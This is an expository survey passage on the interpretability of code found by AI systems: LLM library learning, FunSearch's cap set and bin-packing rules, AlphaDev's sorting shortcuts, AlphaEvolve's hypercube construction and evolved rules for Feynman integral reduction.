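A lemma can also help as a model for a similar proof, and LEGO-Prover's developers believed that many of theirs did. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this with a measure they call soft use. It is essentially the share of a lemma that reappears, in the same order, in a proof:

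```
soft use = (words of the lemma found in order in the proof)
           / (words in the lemma)
```

A lemma of 20 words and symbols scores 0.75 against a proof if 15 of them appear in the proof in the same order. A lemma counts as softly reused if at least two different proofs reach a given score with it.

The prover used the lemmas it received. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 solutions contained a lemma verbatim, and 47 contained a lemma's name. But hardly any lemma was used in more than one problem. As the researchers raised the required score, soft reuse disappeared, but 30 to 40% of solved problems still showed soft use. They found the same pattern with GPT-4o and o3-mini, though they ran these models on only part of the test set.

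Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, give an example of such a lemma:

```
(2^1 + 3^1) × (2^2 + 3^2) × (2^4 + 3^4) × ...  =  3^(2^n) - 2^(2^n)
```

The left side has n factors, and the exponent doubles from each factor to the next. One proof reproduced the lemma almost exactly, with a score of 0.96. The lemma is true, and a reader can check it for small n, but few other problems would need it. It is a step in a single proof, and a reader would probably find it easier to follow there.

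The 2026 paper extends the count to five language models, adding Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1. Across 486 successful LEGO-Prover attempts, only one lemma recurred word for word. TroVE did better on questions about tables, where correct solutions used functions such as `sum_column`, `median` and `mode` thousands of times. These are easy to read, but mainly because people knew the concepts already. The researchers also picked three functions at random from TroVE's libraries, including these two:

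```
def number_of_groups(n, k):
    return n // k

def is_cube(x):
    return x ** 3 == x
```

The first only renames whole-number division. The second is wrong because it returns true only for -1, 0 and 1, whereas someone who trusts the name will expect `is_cube(8)` to be true.

A third system, AgentOptimizer, learned and reused more substantial functions, such as one that calculates the volume and surface area of a cone. But with GPT-4o on geometry problems, the function it used most was named `solve_math_problem_fixed`, which could describe almost any function in the library.

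### Comparisons with equal budgets

The 2024 paper had attributed TroVE's gains to self-consistency. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, explained them more simply by the number of attempts. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question, and the language model it was compared with had apparently made far fewer. They gave both the same number of attempts and selected both systems' answers by majority vote. They also corrected TroVE's code, which had mistakenly held the vote in two stages instead of one.

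| Accuracy on MATH | TroVE | Language model without a library |
|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 20% | 12% |
| Both with 15 attempts | 22% | 24% |
| After correcting TroVE's vote | 25% | 24% |

LEGO-Prover uses 6 to 14 times as much computing per attempt as a simpler method without a library. When both used GPT-4o-mini and roughly equal computing, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of the problems and the simpler method solved 35.9%. With Llama 3.1, LEGO-Prover kept some of its lead, but it did just as well when the researchers stopped it from sharing lemmas between problems, so the lead did not come from reuse. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a library contains general knowledge worth reading. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stress that their results do not show that library learning with language models cannot work.

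### Stronger models

Some results from later in 2026 are more favourable. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write robot control programs and save pieces of code, called skills, for later tasks. They compared runs with and without a skill library under the same time limits. Across three runs, Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times during the first half of a series of 105 simulated tasks. In the whole study, 66 later programs imported one skill for gripping a bowl by its rim. The library helped most when a model succeeded on 30 to 80% of tasks without it, raising its success rate by 12 percentage points on average.

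The contents of the library mattered too. On the 105 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library and 42.4% with its own, which consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects. It succeeded 60.6% of the time with the library Opus 5 had written, so another language model, at least, could use Opus 5's skills.

The results are mixed for a human reader. Finished programs import only 16 to 21% of the skill files from a run, and the most used tenth of skills accounts for 40 to 68% of all uses, so a reader can start with that tenth and may never need most of the rest. But a typical Opus 5 program has 293 lines and imports another 524. The library roughly halves the program, but someone who reads only one program has more code to read in total. The library reduces the total reading only over several programs that share skills. Separate runs also produced the same concepts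 under different names, which suggests that the concepts suit the tasks, but a reader who moves between libraries has to match them up.

Frequent use does not guarantee that code is correct, and readers have the most reason to check the code that a system uses most. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a faulty check for whether an object was in the right place and recorded the check's result as a fact, which all later sessions inherited. The check reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong.

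Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, likewise found that the stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, built a compact library of skills and used it often, while the older GPT-4o built a larger one and used it less. The skills are written instructions, not necessarily code. In a further test with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, average scores were nearly the same whether the models maintained a library (0.582) or simply kept the record of earlier tasks and feedback (0.585). A compact library would, however, be much easier for a person to read than the record of a hundred tasks.

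Some libraries do seem to improve performance. The system in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) outperformed the alternatives at every computing budget tested. High reuse rates alone are weaker evidence. In *LAGO* (2026), agents took 79 to 86% of the procedures they ran from a library, but the paper warns that this measures retrieval, not whether the retrieved content helped. The LAGO system also reduced its starting library from 123 procedures to about 80 by removing duplicates.

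In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) define the ideal library as every component that at least two applications use, and nothing else. For series of eight related websites, their agent built libraries averaging 13.3 components, about 11 of which served three or more sites. Many of the components have familiar names, such as `NavigationBar`, but people worked out how to organise websites long ago.

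The same experiments show that shorter code can have a worse structure. One competing method generated eight versions of a library and kept the one with the shortest description length. It achieved the shortest description length of the complete methods compared, but 13.5% of its code's complexity was in functions with many branches, compared with 10.3% without a library. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that such measures do not fully show whether code is easier to understand, and they did not ask people to judge the components.

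### What people save for later

The pattern-building experiments by Hernandez Cano and colleagues show what people put in a library. Each pattern was a two-colour grid of ten by ten cells. Participants built each one from a few basic shapes, using seven operations such as adding two patterns, mirroring one or inverting it. The researchers call the parts that people saved "helpers".

Half of the 60 participants built 14 patterns, each of which could extend an earlier one. The other half built 16 patterns in groups of four. Within a group, all four contained the same hidden part:

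```
add(part, shape)
subtract(part, shape)
overlap(part, shape)
add(invert(part), shape)
```

The researchers chose the patterns so that nobody could take a shorter route from one to another in the same group. To save effort, people had to notice the part and keep it.

All but two participants saved at least one helper. On average, people added 1.2 helpers per pattern in the first series and 1.3 in the second, or about 16 and 21 in total. Their solutions stayed at three to five steps, even though the same patterns took more and more steps to build from the basic shapes. Individual libraries differed but overlapped considerably. Two models based on GPT-5.2 built smaller libraries, with regular geometric shapes that partly matched people's helpers.

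The researchers also tested a model that applies the usual compression rule, size times number of uses, to past programs. Suppose that the hidden part has four symbols and the first complete pattern in a group has six:

| | Hidden part | Complete first pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the first pattern | 4 × 1 = 4 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Score after all four patterns | 4 × 4 = 16 | 6 × 1 = 6 |

After one pattern, a rule that considers only existing programs favors saving the complete pattern, which will never be useful again. It would favor saving the reusable part only after that part had appeared in a second pattern. Someone who expects more patterns of the same kind can save the part immediately. The researchers call this prospective compression because it aims to shorten future programs as well as existing ones.

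They then measured how much each set of helpers would shorten the whole series, and compared the result with that of the best choice in hindsight. In the first series, both people and the compression model came close to the best choice. In the second, people still came close, but the compression model and the GPT-5.2 models did worse. Compressing past programs can therefore account for people's choices when each task builds on an earlier one, but not when tasks share a part whose value only becomes clear later.

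The comparison probably makes people look somewhat better than they are. The researchers used the helpers that participants saved most often, which filters out individual mistakes, so an individual's library might do worse. They also did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so the results show how useful people's choices were but not how people made them. The paper cites earlier work on drawing with broadly similar findings, in which a system like DreamCoder partly explained which parts people reused but needed further assumptions, such as a preference for efficient hand movements.

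These experiments show how researchers can measure whether a system's abstractions agree with people's: give both the same tasks in the same order and compare the helper functions each saves. By this measure, compression alone only partly reproduces people's choices. However, the participants were building libraries for themselves, and nobody tested whether other people would find their helpers easier to read than a machine's.

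A system that chose functions for future tasks might choose more like people do. But as with functions chosen by a neural guide, readers could not check its reasons just by counting symbols. They would also need the forecast of future tasks that led it to choose each function. The system would have to record that forecast, because readers could not recover it from the code.

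## Programs found by search that people learned from

In most of the examples so far, readers who understood a learned function recognised an idea they already had, such as a polygon or the maximum of a list. In a few cases, mathematicians and programmers have passed a harder test by learning something new from a program that a machine found. Each of the systems they used searches for a single program that scores well on one problem rather than building a library, so readers don't have to work through layers of invented functions.

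### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Its best-known results are on cap sets.

A vector here is a list of n digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors lie on a line if their digits add up to a multiple of three in every position, as with 00, 11 and 22. A cap set is a collection of vectors with no three on a line, and the cap set problem is to find the largest one. For two digits, the largest has four vectors. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six digits, where it is 112. With eight digits there are 6,561 vectors, and far too many possible collections to check every one.

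People write most of the program in advance. This fixed part, the skeleton, builds a cap set one vector at a time:

```
start with an empty set
while any vectors are left:
    add the vector with the highest priority
    discard every vector that would now complete a line
```

The search changes only the priority function, which takes a vector and returns a number. The result is always a valid cap set, however poor the priorities are. FunSearch starts with a function that returns the same number for every vector. If ties go to the vector that comes first in numerical order, the skeleton keeps exactly the vectors that contain no 2, or 256 vectors when each has eight digits.

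To improve the function, FunSearch shows a language model two earlier versions, `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the better one second. The prompt ends with the first line of `priority_v2`, which the model completes. FunSearch runs the new function inside the skeleton and scores it by the size of the resulting cap set. It throws away code that crashes or takes too long, and stores the rest for later prompts. The published results took about a million attempts.

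FunSearch divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success cannot crowd out every other approach. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. When it picks programs for a prompt, it favours those with high scores and, among those with identical scores, shorter ones. Length therefore mostly breaks ties in FunSearch, whereas in DreamCoder it is the main criterion for choosing among working programs.

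### From symmetrical code to larger sets

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 eight-digit vectors, larger than any known for that length at the time. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of that size. The researchers noticed in the code that a vector's priority depends on whether it has the same digit at matching distances from its two ends. This helped them simplify the program by hand into an explicit description of the set.

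Although this cap set can be described, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) write in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* that they still have no satisfying account of why it is so large, and that there may not be one. Jordan Ellenberg had also worked on FunSearch.

Reading the code was more useful in a related problem about admissible sets. An admissible set is a collection of vectors used to combine small cap sets into large ones whose vectors have more digits. All vectors in an admissible set have the same number of non-zero digits, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. For any three of the vectors, there must also be a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or where exactly two of them are 0. Good admissible sets give a lower bound on the capacity C, a growth rate defined so that the largest cap set for n digits has roughly C to the power of n vectors.

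FunSearch found a complete admissible set of 792 vectors, each with twelve digits, seven of them non-zero. Its priority function handled the twelve positions in four groups of three. The researchers suspected a symmetry, checked the set, and found that rotating the three digits within any group always produced another vector in the set.

They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. With twelve digits, accepting one vector now means accepting up to 81, because each of the four groups has three rotations. This shrinks the search space enough to make longer vectors feasible.

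| Admissible set | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|
| Best before FunSearch | 2.2180 |
| 12 digits, unrestricted search | 2.2184 |
| 15 digits, symmetric | 2.2195 |
| 24 digits, symmetric but incomplete | 2.2202 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came after someone had read the code. The first and last bounds differ only slightly, but for vectors of 1,000 digits the last guarantees cap sets roughly 2.7 times as large. Romera-Paredes and colleagues called the improvement the largest in 20 years, though in 2023 the new bound was still far from the best upper bound, 2.756.

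The 24-digit set has 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it is a few lines long. A computer could have tested the 792 vectors of the smaller set for symmetry without anyone reading the program, but only if someone had already thought of these particular groups. The researchers got the idea from reading the code, and they didn't need to know why symmetrical sets work well to use it.

### Two shortcuts in sorting code

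*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that searches for programs at a much lower level. It writes assembly code, in which each instruction does something very small, such as copying or comparing two values. AlphaDev treats programming as a one-player game in which each move adds an instruction to the program. After each move, it receives the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on test inputs. It earns rewards for sorting correctly and for using few instructions or little time. A neural network guides the choice of moves, as in AlphaZero, an earlier system for board games.

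The researchers compared AlphaDev's programs for sorting small lists with the best human-designed ones, which are based on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are out of order.

| Items to sort | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 42 | 46 |

One of the savings comes from what the researchers named the swap move. To sort three values A, B and C, a standard network first puts B and C in order. Its remaining steps then compute three outputs:

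```
min(A, B, C)
max(min(A, C), B)
max(A, C)
```

AlphaDev's version computes `min(A, B)` for the first output, which takes one fewer instruction. This is safe because an earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C, so C cannot be smaller than both other values. Without that step, the three formulas would turn the values 5, 7 and 2 into 5, 7 and 5, losing the 2. Someone who reads only these instructions could easily take them for a mistake, because the step that makes them correct is elsewhere in the program.

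The copy move is similar but comes from a sorting network for eight items. It replaces `max(B, min(A, C, D))` with `max(B, min(A, C))`, which is correct because the earlier steps guarantee that D is at least as large as the smaller of A and C.

AlphaDev produced only the instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues compared them with the known networks, found the differences, and worked out formulas for them and the conditions under which the formulas are valid. With these, a person can check each move in a minute and use it wherever its condition holds. The researchers also translated the programs for three, four and five items into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a widely used standard library, which adopted them after review. For five items, they chose a version with 43 instructions because it led to faster C++ code than the 42-instruction version did.

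Some of the paper's other claims were too strong. It stated that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three items. In response, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gave programs of 14 and 15 instructions. The first contains a loop, and the second looks up each item's destination in a table. AlphaDev used only a subset of the processor's instructions, so the claim may hold within that subset. Neri also wrote a plain C version that compiles to 18 instructions, and AlphaDev's program took 6 to 29% longer in various tests. The swap move is still correct, even though the program it came from turned out not to be the best.

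### A program that people had to decompile

Ellenberg and colleagues' own project shows how much work it can take to extract an idea from code. The mathematicians wanted to find large hypercubes in a network that has a point for every order of n items and connects two points if swapping two items turns one order into the other. A hypercube is the equivalent of a cube in any number of dimensions, and a four-dimensional one has 16 corners.

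The researchers looked for pairs of orders that could be opposite corners of a hypercube, and scored each pair by a quantity that equals the hypercube's dimension when the pair does span one. The best construction they found by hand scored 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

The researchers tried FunSearch first. A run for n = 11 produced a program that returned three orders instead of two, and the scoring code ignored the third. One list in this program started at `n // 3`, where `//` means division without a remainder. In a later program for n = 13, the same list started at `n // 4`. In each case, the expression equals 3. The researchers tried starting the list at 3 every time, and the program then scored 2n − 5 for every n they tested. The result they generalised from the code was only about as good as the one they already had.

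They then switched to AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, and scored every program on all values of n from 10 to 50, so that a trick for a single value would gain little. After running overnight, AlphaEvolve had a program whose scores grew faster than any multiple of n:

| n | Earlier construction | AlphaEvolve's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
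| 64 | 124 | 192 |

Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls that the team had a program that performed well, but they didn't know why. It then took them several days to "decompile" the Python code into something with human meaning. Python is meant for people to read, but this program was long and much of it did nothing useful. It contained a random-search routine that almost never ran, and a search through many possible constructions that always chose the same one.

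For n equal to a power of two, the part that did the work came down to a simple rule: number the positions from 0, write each number in binary, and reverse its digits. With eight items, the result is:

```
position:  000 001 010 011 100 101 110 111
reversed:  000 100 010 110 001 101 011 111
item:       0   4   2   6   1   5   3   7
```

The opposite corner is the same list backwards. From this description, the mathematicians proved that for every power of two, the two orders span a hypercube whose dimension is at least half of the largest possible. They also found a simple description of all its corners, which mathematicians already knew from work on numerical integration and finance.

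The mathematicians had already found this pair of orders for eight items, but they noticed the binary pattern in it only when they had a program that produced the pattern at every length. This is good evidence that people can learn more from a program than from its output.

The search did not favour the clearest code. In AlphaEvolve's logs, the researchers found earlier programs that computed exactly these orders. Those programs did badly when n was not a power of two, so they scored poorly, and the successful program did not descend from them. AlphaEvolve later rediscovered the idea in a longer program that handled every n. A different scoring rule would have rewarded the earlier programs immediately. The prompt may also have mattered. The researchers had asked FunSearch for short code but did not ask AlphaEvolve for it, and AlphaEvolve produced much more code that did nothing.

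AlphaEvolve does not usually lead to discoveries like this one. Ellenberg and colleagues report that it has matched or slightly improved the best known examples in dozens of problems, but that the small improvements are typically hard to interpret. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a large 2025 study by Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and others, did find some examples that extended to infinitely many cases. Ellenberg and colleagues' program was interpretable, led to a general proof and far outperformed earlier constructions, and they doubt that this combination is a coincidence. A simple pattern would explain all three, whereas a slightly better score may come from many small, unrelated adjustments.

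### Untidy rules for Feynman integrals

Physicists use Feynman integrals to predict what happens when particles collide. To calculate a difficult integral, they express it in terms of a few standard ones by solving a large system of equations. They generate the equations from "seeds", which are lists of whole numbers, and a good rule for choosing seeds can make the system far smaller.

von Hippel and Wilhelm (2025), in *Refining Integration-by-Parts Reduction of Feynman Integrals with Machine Learning*, used FunSearch to evolve such a rule for a test problem with seven numbers in each seed.

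| Rule | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| Every seed within basic limits | 14,588 |
| Older rule, used as the starting point | 2,148 |
| Best rule already in use | 92 |
| Evolved rule after 1,000 generations | 214 |
| Evolved rule after 2,400 generations | 92 |
| Evolved rule after 3,800 generations | 88 |

The final rule is slightly better than anything physicists had, but its code is odd. It applies ten tests to a seed. One counts the entries below 1, and four more count the entries below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. For whole numbers, all five counts are the same. Another test checks whether the seed has fewer than four entries, although every seed has seven. For this problem, three of the ten tests are enough:

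```
no entry is greater than 1
the entries add up to at least 3
at least four entries are positive
```

In the second test, a comment reads "Number of nonzero elements in a_list", but the code below it calculates the sum of the entries and stores it as `nz`. The same comment appears in the rule with 92 seeds. That rule rejects `[1 1 1 0 0 0 -1]` because the entries add up to 2, while a reader who trusts the comment would count four non-zero entries and expect the seed to pass. The error matters because the condition on the sum makes the evolved rule equivalent to the best one already in use.

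Other conditions work only by accident. The rule with 214 seeds rejects any seed with more than four even numbers, which shortens the list in this test but has no known justification. In another run, FunSearch started from an almost empty function instead of the older rule. After 34 hours it had reached 476 seeds, with a function that checks, among other things, whether a list of seven numbers contains more than ten ones, which can never be true. Good starting code with accurate comments seems to help both the search and the reader, though the evidence is a single comparison.

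von Hippel and Wilhelm noticed that the better rules used totals and counts instead of individual entries. They gave these quantities to an older kind of evolutionary search that combines building blocks chosen by people. It found an equally good rule much faster. After they removed its redundant parts, the rule was a single inequality:

```
4 × (sum of all entries) + (number of negative entries)
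    > 15 × (sum of entries above 1) + 12
```

The inequality is shorter than the three tests but, like some other highly compressed forms, harder to understand. For instance, the multiplier 15 is there only to make the inequality fail whenever an entry is greater than 1.

The researchers call these strategies "fully interpretable". The description is fair once someone has tidied them up, but tidying requires knowing that the entries are whole numbers, that there are seven of them, and which seeds other parts of the software already exclude. The researchers understood the rule but still could not say whether requiring four positive entries would work for other integrals.

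Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-assisted Optimization for Feynman Integral Reduction*, got a more general result by giving FunSearch a simpler problem. Their seeds had only two numbers, and the evolved function had to rank them instead of accepting or rejecting them. Similar functions emerged repeatedly over ten runs, and the researchers generalised them by hand to seeds of any length. In the version they used for their tests, a seed's priority is higher if the sum of two distances is smaller:

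```
distance from the seed to zero + distance from the seed to the target
```

The target is the list of numbers for the integral to be calculated. The new formula adds a seed's distance from zero to its distance from the target, and a smaller total means a higher priority. With two numbers, the seeds above any given priority therefore lie inside an ellipse with zero and the target as its foci. An older rule ranks seeds by the sum of their entries, so (9, 6) and (14, 1) rank equally. If the target is (15, 10), the new formula gives them totals of about 18.0 and 23.1, so (9, 6) ranks higher because it lies directly between zero and the target.

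For one complicated integral, the formula needed 7,109 seeds, while the best rule already in use needed 21,740,796, a factor of 3,058 more. For several other integrals it made no difference. Both studies used FunSearch on the same kind of problem in the same year, so the method alone does not determine how readable the result is. Song and colleagues chose a problem small enough to draw on a page, and they looked for what the best functions had in common instead of interpreting one top function line by line.

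### What the successful cases have in common

In all the successful cases, the code responsible for the result was short, even when the whole program was not. People had also fixed much of the structure beforehand. The FunSearch skeleton lets a priority function affect only the order in which the program adds vectors to the set, so a reader knows the function's purpose before reading it. AlphaDev had no skeleton, but the known sorting networks served a similar purpose because experts could see exactly where its programs differed from them. In each case, experts also asked why the code worked and tested their guesses.

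A more recent example shows that short code and a skeleton aren't enough without that last step. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026) tried to divide the numbers from 1 to N into five groups so that no group contains two different numbers and their sum. In their skeleton, a fixed check rejects forbidden placements, and an evolved function decides which group to try first for each number. The method reached N = 195, one short of the published record.

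The function combines several quantities, such as the size of a group and how far it extends, each with its own coefficient. A person can read every term, but the researchers have not tested what each coefficient contributes. So far, nobody seems to have learned a new principle from the function.

In this case, the output is easier to understand than the program. The largest group consists of 67 and all the numbers from 69 to 135. Its two smallest members add up to 136, which is too large to be in the group, so it is easy to see that the group is valid. The researchers later reached N = 207 with a solver that can revise earlier choices. They narrowed its search using patterns from a solution by Fred Rowley, such as groups that repeat every four numbers between 100 and 120. As with FunSearch's admissible sets, a pattern that a person had noticed made a larger search possible, but here the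 pattern came from Rowley's solution rather than from evolved code.

People can also learn from systems that have no readable program. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the board game Go, on the neural network AlphaGo Zero. By playing against itself, the network first rediscovered opening patterns that people had developed over many centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own, which top players now study and use. The players learned these patterns from the moves alone. But the moves did not come with a rule for new positions, whereas the reversed binary digits gave the mathematicians a rule for every power of two, which they could then prove.

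## Readable code and predictable behaviour

The paper that introduced FunSearch also applied it to a practical problem, packing items into bins. Two critics, Herrmann and Pallez, asked whether people who read the evolved packing rules can tell what the rules do and why they work well. The answer is more or less yes for one rule, but no for another that is much shorter.

### Packing items as they arrive

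Every bin has the same capacity, and the goal is to pack all the items into as few bins as possible. In the online version of the problem, items arrive one at a time, and the program has to place each one before it sees the next. It can always open a new bin. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, describe the standard rules. Suppose that an item of size 50 arrives and that three bins are in use, which have room for 65, 90 and 56 and were opened in that order:

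| Rule | Where it puts an item | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| FirstFit | the earliest bin with enough room | the bin with 65 |
| BestFit | the fullest bin with enough room | the bin with 56 |
| WorstFit | the emptiest bin in use | the bin with 90 |

FunSearch evolves a function that gives each bin a score. The fixed part of the program then puts the item into the bin with the highest score, or the first such bin if several are tied. The search started from BestFit.

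### Eleven branches and two thresholds

The first rule, c12, is for bins of 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. With clearer variable names, it reads:

```
left = room - item
if left <= 2:  return 4
if left <= 3:  return 3
if left <= 5:  return 2
if left <= 7:  return 1
if left <= 9:  return 0.9
if left <= 12: return 0.95
if left <= 15: return 0.97
if left <= 18: return 0.98
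if left <= 20: return 0.98
if left <= 21: return 0.98
return 0.99
```

Here `room` is the space in a bin before the item goes in, and `left` is the space that would remain afterwards. An empty bin would have at least 50 left, so it scores 0.99. The six branches from 9 to 21 all give lower scores, so the program never uses a bin that falls under them. The differences between their scores, such as 0.9 for leaving 9 and 0.95 for leaving 12, therefore have no effect, and a single branch could replace all six.

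The remaining branches approximate a rule with two thresholds. If the item would leave 7 or less in some bin, c12 chooses roughly as BestFit does. Otherwise, it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 left, as FirstFit would. In the example above, c12 picks the bin with 56, which leaves 6. Without that bin, BestFit would choose the one with 65 and leave 15, while c12 would skip it and use the one with 90.

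Herrmann and Pallez tested this reading by writing the two-threshold version and running it and c12 on 1,000 series of 500 items. The two versions used the same number of bins in 68.8% of the series and never differed by more than one. They differ because c12 gives the same score to a bin that would have 4 units of space left and one that would have 5, while the simplified version chooses the fuller one.

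The explanation for c12's success is also fairly simple. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 left can never receive another item, and that space is wasted. c12 avoids placing an item where it would leave such a gap, which keeps the bin open for a tighter fit later. This helps only if enough items are still to come. In the experiments, c12 used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit for 500 items, but on average it did worse than BestFit for fewer than 90 items.

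### A score that depends on the next bin along

The second rule, c14, is for bins of 100 and items drawn from a Weibull distribution, which in this case produces sizes mostly between 20 and 60. It takes three lines:

```
score = (room - max(room))**2 / item + room**2 / item**2 + room**2 / item**3
score[room > item] *= -1
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
```

`room` lists the space left in each bin, and `**2` means squared. The first line gives each bin a number that is large for full bins and small for empty ones. The second makes the number negative unless the item fills the bin exactly. If the function ended there, its behaviour would be easy to describe. It would use a perfect fit if there is one and otherwise open a new bin.

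The third line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. A bin now scores well if it is fairly empty and the bin before it is fairly full. The neighbour has no obvious relevance, since the order of the list only records when the program opened each bin. Herrmann and Pallez write that at this point they could no longer interpret the rule from its code alone.

For example, suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two bins are in use, with room for 45 and 70. The first empty bin comes after them in the list.

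| Order of the bins | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 70, empty | −76.9, 51.3, 19.2 | the bin with 70 |
| 70, 45, empty | −25.6, −51.3, 70.5 | a new bin |

The item and the bins are the same in both rows, but c14 makes a different choice in each. Someone who knows only how full the bins are cannot predict the choice.

To find out what c14 does in practice, Herrmann and Pallez ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with what WorstFit would have done. When both used an old bin, it was usually the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin although an old one had enough room. The researchers then looked at how much space WorstFit would have left in those cases, and found that it was mostly less than about 21. They arrived at this description:

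```
if the item fits some bin exactly, use that bin
otherwise, use the emptiest bin in use if it would have more than about 21 left
otherwise, open a new bin
```

The number 21 does not appear anywhere in the code. The two-bin example shows where such a threshold could come from. With the bins in the first order, c14 uses the second bin only if at least 21 would be left in it, because otherwise the empty bin has a higher score. If the first bin had room for 50 instead of 45, the threshold would be 24. With hundreds of bins this calculation becomes impractical, and the researchers needed several rounds of experiments, some of them unproductive, to reach a description that is still only approximate. It predicts the bin with 70 for both rows of the table, which is wrong for the second.

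Herrmann and Pallez conclude that they studied c14 much as they would have studied a black box. For packing, they take Kim and colleagues' definition of interpretability to mean that someone reading the code should be able to predict that it will beat BestFit. This is more demanding than predicting a single decision, which anyone with a calculator can do for c14. *VRPAgent* (2025), a paper on evolved rules for planning vehicle routes, makes a similar distinction. Three specialists with 8 to 18 years of experience assessed first whether the code was readable and then whether anyone knew why it worked well.

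Comments don't necessarily help. A later system, Evolution of Heuristics, evolves plain-language descriptions together with the code. It produced another rule for the same items as c14, and one comment in that rule describes a term meant "to penalize large bins". But the code adds 0.8 to the score of a bin that would have more than three times the item's size left, and 0.3 to all others. Since the highest score wins, this rewards large bins.

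### A simpler rule with the same idea

The two evolved rules turned out to share a principle, which Herrmann and Pallez wrote as a rule with two adjustable thresholds, a and b:

```
if some bin would have at most a left, use the fullest such bin
otherwise, choose among the bins that would have more than b left
if there are none, open a new bin
```

The second step can use FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit. The researchers tried many values of a and b on each kind of data. This took minutes on a laptop, whereas a FunSearch run takes days.

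| Items | Best version | a | b | Bins saved compared with the evolved rule | Compared with BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull | WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

The margins over the evolved rules are small. For 5,000 Weibull items, which need about 2,000 bins, a 0.12% margin is two or three bins. But even these margins show that c14's odd arithmetic gave it no advantage over a rule people can follow.

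The simpler rule is also easier to adapt. In *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, the slides for a talk, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) suggest setting a to a third of the smallest item and b to one more than the smallest item. For items from 20 to 100, this gives roughly 7 and 21, the numbers in c12. Someone who knows the reason for the thresholds can therefore guess good values for new data. They can also see when the rule will fail. If every item is smaller than b, the rule can leave almost b units unused in each bin. With bins of capacity 100 and a b of 21, it could then need about 27% more bins than necessary.

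Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who developed FunSearch, can fairly reply that they had noticed the main idea themselves. They wrote in 2023 that several of the evolved rules choose the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave more space, which avoids small gaps that nothing is likely to fill. They also used "interpretable" to mean only that programs are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That comparison is sensible for cap sets, but it is less informative for a packing rule, where the alternative is BestFit.

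Herrmann and Pallez concede that they followed the process the FunSearch team proposed, in which the system suggests a solution and researchers look for interesting features in it. They also admit that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find one. But they argue that the patterns were not explicit in the code and emerged only from its behaviour. This is true of c14 but less convincing for c12, whose code contains both 7 and 21. They also seem to have become more negative about interpretability over time. In their 2025 slides they call the evolved rules interpretable, adding "not that easily ?" in brackets, while in the paper they say that c14 is not interpretable.

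### Two rules and ten thousand steps

Someone can understand every line of a program and still not know what it will do over a long run. The best-known illustration is Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton described in 1986. The ant moves on an endless grid of white and black squares and repeats these steps:

```
on a white square, turn right; on a black square, turn left
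change the colour of the square
move forward one square
```

On an all-white grid, the ant first walks around a block of four squares. It then returns to its starting square, which is now black, turns left and leaves the block. For about 500 steps the pattern it draws is roughly symmetrical, and for the next 10,000 or so it looks random. Then the ant suddenly begins to repeat a sequence of 104 steps that carries it away diagonally forever, building what researchers call a highway.

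The ant's rules don't mention a highway or the number 104. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), a mathematician who had never seen the ant run could predict its path only by simulating it step by step. Small changes to the starting grid also make a large difference. *Ants on the highway* (2024) reports that if one square near the ant starts black, the disorderly phase mostly lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

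In every simulation that started with a finite number of black squares, the ant has eventually built a highway, but nobody has proved that it always will. Results for similar rules do little to settle the question. In *Sideways on the highways*, Lutfalla (2025) found two ants on grids with more than two colours that build highways from some finite starting patterns but behave differently when started from others.

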